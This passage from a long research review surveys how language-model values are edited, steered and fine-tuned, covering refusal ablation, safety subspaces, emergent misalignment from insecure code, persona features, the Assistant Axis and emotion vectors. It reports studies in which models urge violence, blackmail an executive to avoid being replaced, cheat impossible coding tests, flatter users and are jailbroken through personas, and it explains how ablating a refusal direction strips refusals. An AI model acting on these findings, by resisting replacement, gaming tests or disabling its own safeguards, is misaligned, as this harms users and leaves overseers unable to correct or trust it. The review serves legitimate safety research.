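A single edit could also change how often the model chose the moral answer in other scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to shift a model's overall moral alignment, but their own definition of a successful edit requires the model's behaviour to stay the same on every input outside the target. By that standard, a broad shift is a side effect. An edit meant for one conversation about group work also changed the model's answers to other moral questions, so it failed to isolate a disposition, just as edits to facts fail to isolate a fact. Editing changed answers most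 in scenarios about justice and virtue, and less in those about duties.

The edits seemed to leave general abilities intact. In Llama-3-8B, average scores on two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests fell by at most 1.2 percentage points after edits with either weight-changing method. However, one of these tests, the school maths benchmark GSM8K, provides very little evidence. The unedited model scored 99.6% on it, whereas Sun and colleagues measured 74.7% for the same model. Huang's team probably used a version of the test that was too easy, or scored too leniently, to detect moderate damage.

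### Making a steering change permanent

A disposition is easier to write into the weights as a direction than as a fact. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds the output, o = Wx, to the residual stream. Ablating a direction v̂ of length 1 from this output gives:

o′ = o − v̂(v̂ᵀo) = (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)Wx

The matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. Because the same multiplication applies to every input, an editor can do it once, in advance:

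W′ = (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)W

The edited layer produces the same output as the original layer with ablation. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the toy network in the first section, I − v̂v̂ᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). This matrix turns an output of (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before.

To keep a direction, such as the one for refusal, entirely out of the residual stream, an editor has to change every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, and any constant terms. This makes the intervention permanent but no more specific, since it has the same wanted and unwanted effects as ablating the direction while the model runs.

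The ablation edit is also rank-one, since it subtracts v̂ multiplied by the row v̂ᵀW. This row responds to any input that would make the layer write along v̂, whereas ROME's row picks out the key of one subject. The ablation edit is therefore better suited to changing a disposition.

Steer2Edit, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, uses this form but varies the strength. It treats every attention head and every MLP neuron as a separate component with its own output weights Wᵢ, and changes each by

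ΔWᵢ = λᵢv̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ

Here v̂ᵢ is the steering direction for that layer and k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv̂ᵢ scaled to length 1. Setting λᵢ to minus the length of Wᵢᵀv̂ᵢ would give ablation. Steer2Edit instead makes λᵢ positive for components whose average output points along the direction and negative for those whose average output points against it, and leaves weakly aligned components unchanged. This is meant to strengthen the behaviour where the model already produces it and disturb the model less elsewhere.

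The table shows the main results. Refusal is the average rate under the two jailbreak attacks, truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, and ability is the average score on maths, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Target | Target before | Target after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Refusal | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
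| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refusal | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Truthfulness | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The Qwen model became much harder to jailbreak with almost no loss of ability, while the largest Llama model lost nearly a third of its score on the ability tests. The researchers chose settings by how much they improved the target behaviour, so gentler settings might have done less damage. Even so, Steer2Edit usually preserved more ability than ordinary steering did for the same change in behaviour.

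Steer2Edit distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than ordinary steering did. The unedited Llama-2-7B refused 60.1% of about 1,000 harmless requests chosen because cautious models tend to refuse them. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%, while ordinary steering raised it to 76.0%. Under attack, ordinary steering's refusal rate was 80.1%, lower than Steer2Edit's.

The edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a small number of attention heads. Other researchers instead steered models toward Schwartz's values by amplifying value neurons, which are MLP neurons. Edits to shorten a model's reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons. This is some evidence that refusal depends on fewer components than reasoning length does, but the large losses in the Llama models suggest that the refusal components, or the directions they write along, also matter for other tasks.

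### Looking for a safety subspace

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights. If it did, a developer could filter out any part of a later update that interfered with safety and keep the rest. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in two Llama models and three Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 to 7 billion weights.

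They began with the difference between the weights of each aligned model, the version after post-training, and those of its base model:

Δ_A = W_A − W₀

For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition split this difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change lay along each. If the columns of U are the top k directions, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an update that lies in their span and discards the rest.

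The researchers next fine-tuned the aligned model on one of two datasets. The first contained 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA. The second contained 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a collection of requests and answers labelled for safety. Each run produced an update Δ_T, which they could either restrict to the alignment directions or filter to remove those directions:

restricted: W_A + PΔ_T

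filtered: W_A + (I − P)Δ_T

With only one direction, the filter would be the matrix I − v̂v̂ᵀ from the ablation edit, but applied to the weight changes from fine-tuning rather than to the aligned weights.

Maths skill was measured as accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The control repeated each projection with directions picked at random from the same alignment update.

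Restricting an update to the top alignment directions preserved more of what the model had learned than restricting it to random directions, for both harmful training and maths. This suggests that the top directions are not specific to safety, since they should then have had a large advantage for harmful training and none for maths. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, the full maths update raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Keeping only the part of the update within the top half of the alignment directions gave 55%, or 57% of the gain, compared with 43% for a random half. The table gives the same calculation for all five models.

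| Model | Maths gain kept, top half | Maths gain kept, random half | Rise in harm kept, top half | Rise in harm kept, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The top half did better than the random half in all ten comparisons, although it contained no more of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful. The advantage was bigger for harm than for maths in four of the five models, so the directions may still have some special connection to safety. This evidence is weak because the maths gains were as small as 7 percentage points and the published accuracies are rounded to whole points.

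A developer is more likely to face a single update that mixes useful and harmful learning. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on data that were 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. In Qwen-2.5 7B, this raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harm score from 1.30 to 1.96. They then filtered out more and more of the alignment directions.

Maths skill and harmfulness fell together as more was filtered out. Both had to return to their starting levels eventually, because removing everything would restore the aligned model, but a useful filter would have removed most of the harm first. Filtering out the top alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as filtering out random ones but reduced maths skill faster, so the alignment directions were a worse filter for harm. Filtering individual layers did no better.

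The researchers repeated the tests on models they had tuned only on safe answers and found the same pattern. They did this because ordinary alignment training teaches helpfulness along with safety, which could by itself explain why its directions are mixed.

Finally, they looked for a safety subspace outside the top alignment directions by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The harmful fine-tuning update overlapped most with the maths update. If there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped strongly with the alignment update, because both affect safety, though in opposite ways.

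These tests could miss a small or differently organized safety component. The projection restricts the directions a matrix writes along, but not the inputs that make it write. Two updates could write along the same directions in response to quite different requests, much as ROME's edits for Paris and Rome might write similar kinds of value for different keys. The overlap measure has the same limitation, and it also focuses on the directions that account for most of an update, so it could miss a single important direction among hundreds of others.

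Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. Yet removing a single direction, called the refusal direction, from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. These findings can both be true if the refusal direction is not among the directions along which activations vary most, since activations also vary with topic, wording and much else. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, separate block of safety weights, but not against a small component that controls one kind of safe behaviour.

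### Sparse safety weights

According to a summary by Ponkshe and colleagues, Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) found sparse regions of a model's weights whose removal weakens its safety. Freezing those regions during later fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe.

These regions nearly pass the test of necessity, since the model becomes less safe without them. But freezing them doesn't keep the model safe during later training, which suggests that the rest of the network can change enough to bypass them. A developer who replaced the sparse weights to swap a model's values therefore could not assume that the new behaviour would survive further training.

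### Training around existing abilities

The strongest evidence that safety can change with little effect on abilities comes from a training method called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. It looks for directions that matter to abilities and keeps safety training away from them, rather than looking for directions that carry safety.

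Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, a measure of error, the fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_ref is the gradient on a sample of general tasks, a small change Δθ in the weights alters the loss on those tasks by approximately

change in loss ≈ g_ref · Δθ

This is zero when the change is at right angles to g_ref. OGPSA therefore computes gradients on a few sets of general examples and subtracts from each safety gradient the part that lies along them:

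g̃ = g_safe − U(Uᵀg_safe)

The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the reference gradients. The main experiments used only two reference gradients, one from examples of helpful answers and one from examples about truthfulness. Each required just 100–200 examples.

Two chat models received further safety training in two stages, with and without the projection. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, and WildChat is another safety test. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

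| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Standard training | OGPSA | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Standard training | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

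OGPSA reduced the damage to some abilities but did not remove the conflict between safety and capability. In Qwen, it prevented almost all of the loss in instruction following, and the model was about as safe as after standard training. But its score on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, fell slightly more than after standard training. In Llama, OGPSA prevented more than half of the loss on IFEval but lost some of the safety gain, especially on WildChat.

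The choice of examples also affected which abilities the method protected. In one experiment with Qwen, standard training cut the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. The score was 1.94 with only the helpfulness direction protected and 3.17 with only the truthfulness direction protected. A developer would have to know in advance which abilities to protect. The mathematical guarantee also covers only small steps and the chosen examples.

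### How far the results conflict

OGPSA and the projection experiments start from different material, which helps explain why OGPSA appears to separate safety from abilities while the projection experiments appear to show that this is impossible. Sun and colleagues had separate gradients for safety and for general tasks, and could keep them apart before either changed the model. Ponkshe's team tried to divide an update in which maths and harmful learning were already mixed, which is much harder.

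OGPSA also restricts training very little. It rules out two directions in a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight, which leaves a vast number of ways to make the model safer. It requires only that safety training can avoid a few directions that matter to abilities. A safety subspace requires much more, because the directions that matter for safety would have to matter for little else.

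When Sun and colleagues computed the protected directions only once, at the start of training, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, no better than without the method. When they recomputed the directions every five steps, the score was 3.35. The directions that matter to an ability therefore shift as the weights change, as one would expect if abilities and safety share machinery instead of occupying separate, fixed regions.

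A more direct comparison would filter the mixed update using reference gradients from maths problems. If this kept the useful part and removed most of the harmful part, then Ponkshe's filter failed because of the directions it used. If it did not, that would be stronger evidence that the two kinds of learning are entangled in the weights.

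## Narrow changes that alter the whole character

A developer who wants to change one value needs to know what else will change with it. One way to find out is to train a model on a single bad habit and test its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

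A popular explanation is that a chat model's value-related behaviours belong to a character. The model learns from its training text which traits tend to go together in people, so strengthening one trait also strengthens the traits that usually accompany it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A persona may behave differently at work and among friends, but its values must stay consistent.

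### Hostile answers from insecure code

In a study that *Nature* published in January 2026, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users never asked for the flaw, and the answers never mentioned it. After this training, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

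To measure the effect, Betley's team asked open-ended questions and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes most gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the team had picked for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% is a better guide to how far the change spread.

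The team also trained two sets of control models, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One set learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly misaligned.

According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the models in the teaching condition still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models did, so the coding habit alone did not cause the hostility. Betley's team suggested that the cause was the lack of a reason for writing insecure code. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes one for a class.

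Later tests made the teaching result less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests, adding a line about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models from the teaching condition gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of the reworded questions and almost none of the original ones. For GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. An innocent reason for the requests therefore prevented nearly all the misaligned answers in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it partly confined them to conversations that resembled the training data.

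### Which models and which training data

Training on insecure code does not have this effect on most models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly misaligned both times, and three others did once. In one test, they gave two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 the start of a sentence about being betrayed. The version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

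Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied a malicious tone from its training examples. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a persona such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

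### Features for misaligned characters

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues broke its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Joad and colleagues had done for refusal. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

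The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several of the others are active on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. None of the ten is obviously connected to programming.

Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main experiments. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

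Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening the features for malicious characters reduces the error on the fine-tuning data because it makes insecure code more likely, but it also makes everything else those characters do more likely.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on open models. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then steered the aligned versions with features whose descriptions suggested misaligned characters. As a control, they steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, using the highest rate each feature reached with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

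| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Average chosen feature | Average random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23–27% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–27% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 4.6% | 0.06% |

Most of the chosen features did little, but a few had large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with random features had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not alone explain these results.

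### Reversing the effect

Steering against one feature in Gemma 2 cut misalignment to about 1%, whichever kind of advice had caused it. However, steering against the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. A feature can therefore be sufficient for misaligned behaviour without being necessary, because fine-tuning may have produced the behaviour in another way.

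Wang and colleagues summarize a simpler method used by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who computed a difference-in-means direction from a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many misaligned models trained in different ways made them more aligned. They also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

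A little more training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code on about 120 secure examples, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that misalignment is located in a few directions and that those directions are enough to produce it. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker, because ablation and steering do not always remove the behaviour. The directions are clearly not specific to one value. Training that should have changed only how a model writes code also changed its honesty, medical advice and attitude toward people, and steering along a single direction can reproduce much of that change.

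These traits do not always change together. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering it toward a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

Abilities changed less than character. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on science questions, maths and instruction-following. In six of the models, the average score changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the share of coherent answers to the misalignment questions fell by 11 points in Llama-3.3-70B and 27 points in Qwen3-8B, so the ability tests missed some of the damage.

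### The Assistant Axis

A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without any training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction of this shift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers, and averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role.

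Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to these averages. In all three models, the main axis ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and consultant. Each model's normal behaviour as an AI assistant lay almost at the consultant end. The roles' positions along this axis were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

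The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's mean activation as the default assistant and its mean activation across the roles. This direction was close to the main axis along which the roles differed. It also affected models that had not yet been post-trained. When the researchers steered these models toward the Assistant end, they more often completed the phrase "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned.

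### How conversations drift

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user, to see when models leave their usual character. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

The user's latest message was a good predictor of a model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53–0.77) but a poor predictor of how far the model had just moved (R² of 0.10). A model may therefore drift mainly because the user keeps sending messages that call for a different character. In one conversation, a model that had moved away from the Assistant end returned when the user asked for practical explanations.

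Drift made harmful behaviour more likely. The researchers asked models to play a role, then asked a harmful question. The farther the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

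The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not which values the model holds. Moving a model back toward the Assistant makes it safer because its developers trained the Assistant to be harmless. If they had trained a harmful default character, the same intervention would presumably preserve the harm.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues limited drift with a method they call activation capping. They set a minimum position τ on the axis and changed an activation only if it fell below that minimum:

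h′ = h − v̂ · min(h·v̂ − τ, 0)

For example, capping could use the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the toy network and a minimum of 3. The activation (2, 1) extends 2 units along this direction, so capping adds 1 more unit along it and gives (2.6, 1.8). The activation (5, 5) extends 7 units, so capping leaves it unchanged.

Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence held steady, and a few rose slightly. The researchers had compared many combinations of layers and minimums on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

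The jailbreaks had worked 65–89% of the time across the three original models, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to about 26–35% of the prompts. Capping also helped in a simulated conversation with a user in distress. Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind when uncapped, but with capping it identified the signs of distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

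These results suggest that a developer can stabilize a whole character with little loss of ability, but they do not show that anyone can change one of its values alone. Lu and colleagues used simulated users and fairly small models, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the balance between safety and ability may differ in the strongest current systems.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

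A direction in a model's activations can change how ethically the model behaves even if it doesn't represent a value. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

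The resulting emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same. The researchers stress that such results do not imply the model feels anything.

They next steered the model in a test where it could blackmail someone. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

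Another experiment measured reward hacking, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. The model had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could cheat with a formula that works only when the numbers are evenly spaced, as they were in the tests. The table shows results for one blackmail scenario and this coding task, with steering vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

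| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| Toward calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |

The pattern was similar across seven impossible coding tasks, where reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering toward it. Steering toward desperation could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning, so someone reading it might not have noticed the cause.

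The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The final version recognizes this scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 22% as the blackmail rate across a set of scenarios, but the full paper reports that rate for only one scenario.

### Changing conduct without changing a value

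Steering toward calm probably changes how the model responds to pressure, while its general view of blackmail may stay the same. The blackmail results alone could suggest that the model had become more honest or more respectful of people, but the calm vector came from stories about calm characters, with no reference to blackmail. The vector also responds to calm in any character, including the user, so it does not specifically represent the assistant's priorities.

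Results for the other emotion vectors support this reading. Steering toward either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model reasoned confidently that blackmail was justified, so a model that seems composed may still behave badly.

A model can blackmail less often and still behave worse. With strong steering toward anger, the model blackmailed the executive less often because it told the whole company about the affair instead. Steering toward calm made the model more likely to flatter users or go along with their false beliefs.

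Emotion vectors also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style Elo ratings. Steering toward bliss while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering toward hostility lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with bliss and 15% with hostility. As in the experiments that made a meaningless place seem more pleasant, the steering may have changed how attractive an option looked without changing what the model finds attractive.

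Researchers could vary the pressure on a model to test whether steering it toward calm changes a value or only a temporary state. If steering increases the model's respect for people, it should also reduce dishonesty when the model faces no threat. If it only weakens the model's response to threats, it should make little difference in those conditions.

### A character or something simpler

*Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes a detailed version of the character explanation, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues (2026). During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Further training data act as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. This explanation fits the teaching experiment well, because the same insecure code suggests a different character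 when the user has asked for it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned lost more of their alignment, as one would expect if they had more to lose. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It was not broadly misaligned at first, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although fine-tuning may also weaken other parts of the Assistant's character.

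Schreiber and Goldstein emphasize overtraining. In the models that became misaligned, misalignment appeared late in training, after they had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill. Stopping training early avoided it in five of seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This is useful to developers, but it explains when misalignment appears better than why the answers turn hostile. The comparison models trained just as long on secure code without becoming as misaligned.

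Some apparent misalignment may be a loss of capability. A less capable model will give more false answers, and a judge may score those as hallucination or deception. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model that Domingues and colleagues tested, also lost 6.7 percentage points on the ability tests. However, most models changed their behaviour without a comparable loss, so lost capability explains only part of the effect.

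The type of training text also matters, and the character explanation accounts for this less easily. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from these documents reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

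A supporter of the character explanation could reply that an answer in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. *Story Imprinting* offers some support, since it reports that assistants absorb traits from stories about human characters who resemble them. But Vetter and colleagues could not rule out that the question-and-answer format, or the style of machine-written text, caused the difference.

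Even if character is the right idea, models do not have a single dial that runs from good to evil. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 50% to 60% gives Δ = 0.2. The researchers compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original questions, but it increased discrimination by 0.18.

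Some of this unevenness seems to come from what a model learned before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing characters, but also the idea that safety training was weaker in some areas than in others.

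Misalignment can also depend on small cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. When they instead took a misaligned model and trained it further on 10,000 harmless examples, the rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The quick repair by Wang and colleagues may therefore have left some misalignment that their questions did not reveal.

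Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. If a persona is a speaker with consistent values, a model whose hostility depends on the format of its answer does not behave like a single persona. It could be switching between several, but that explanation predicts less, because almost any pattern of behaviour would fit some set of personas. To test it, researchers would have to identify the personas in advance and predict which cues bring out each one.

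## What else changes when a model is steered

Fine-tuning a model on one bad habit can change its whole character. Steering is a smaller intervention, but it also has side effects, some of which follow from simple arithmetic.

### How a push spreads

Suppose a later part of the network reads some property along a direction u of length 1, so that its reading of an activation h is u·h. Steering with αv changes the reading to

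u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

The last term, the side effect, equals the length of the push times the cosine of the angle between u and v.

Suppose v is a direction for caution, u is a direction for formality, and the push along v is 20 units long. If the cosine between v and u is 0.3, the formality reading rises by 6. If that reading normally has a standard deviation of 2, the shift is three standard deviations, which could easily show in the text.

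An overlap of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine that small would shift the formality reading by only a third of a unit. A much larger overlap reflects structure the model has learned, perhaps because cautious people also tend to write formally.

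Steering has to change some readings. If 3,584 parts of the network read along directions at right angles to one another, the squares of the shifts in their readings always add up to 20², or 400. Choosing a different v only changes how that total is divided among the readings.

Side effects can occur even when u and v are at right angles, because later layers are nonlinear. An MLP neuron adds almost nothing to the stream when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If this sum is −1 for some request and the push raises it by 3, the neuron now adds about 2 units along its output weights, which may point along u. For another request, where the sum was −5, the same push barely changes the neuron's output.

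The rescaling between layers can also cause side effects. If an activation of length 10 extends 6 units along u, its reading along u is 0.6 after it is rescaled to length 1. A push of 15 units at right angles to both the activation and u increases the length to about 18, so the rescaled reading falls to 0.33.

### Five targets and nine kinds of behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used 18 datasets covering nine kinds of behaviour, and steered toward five targets:

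- answering harmful requests instead of refusing them
- fewer claims that contradict a text in the prompt
- fewer invented facts
- less agreement with toxic statements about social groups
- fewer stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions

The study also tested models' reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. It didn't try to strengthen refusal, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse almost everything.

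The researchers compared five steering methods. DIM ablates a difference-in-means direction. ACE does the same, then moves the activation to a level typical of examples without the behaviour. CAA adds a difference-in-means vector computed from multiple-choice questions. PCA and LAT add a direction along which activations, or the differences between pairs of activations, vary most.

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Entanglement combines the changes in all the other scores:

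entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Entanglement can be modest even when steering has a serious side effect. If one score out of 16 falls by 40 percentage points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only 10%. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for Llama. Higher numbers are better, and a negative number means steering made the target behaviour worse.

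| Method | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| DIM | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| LAT | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

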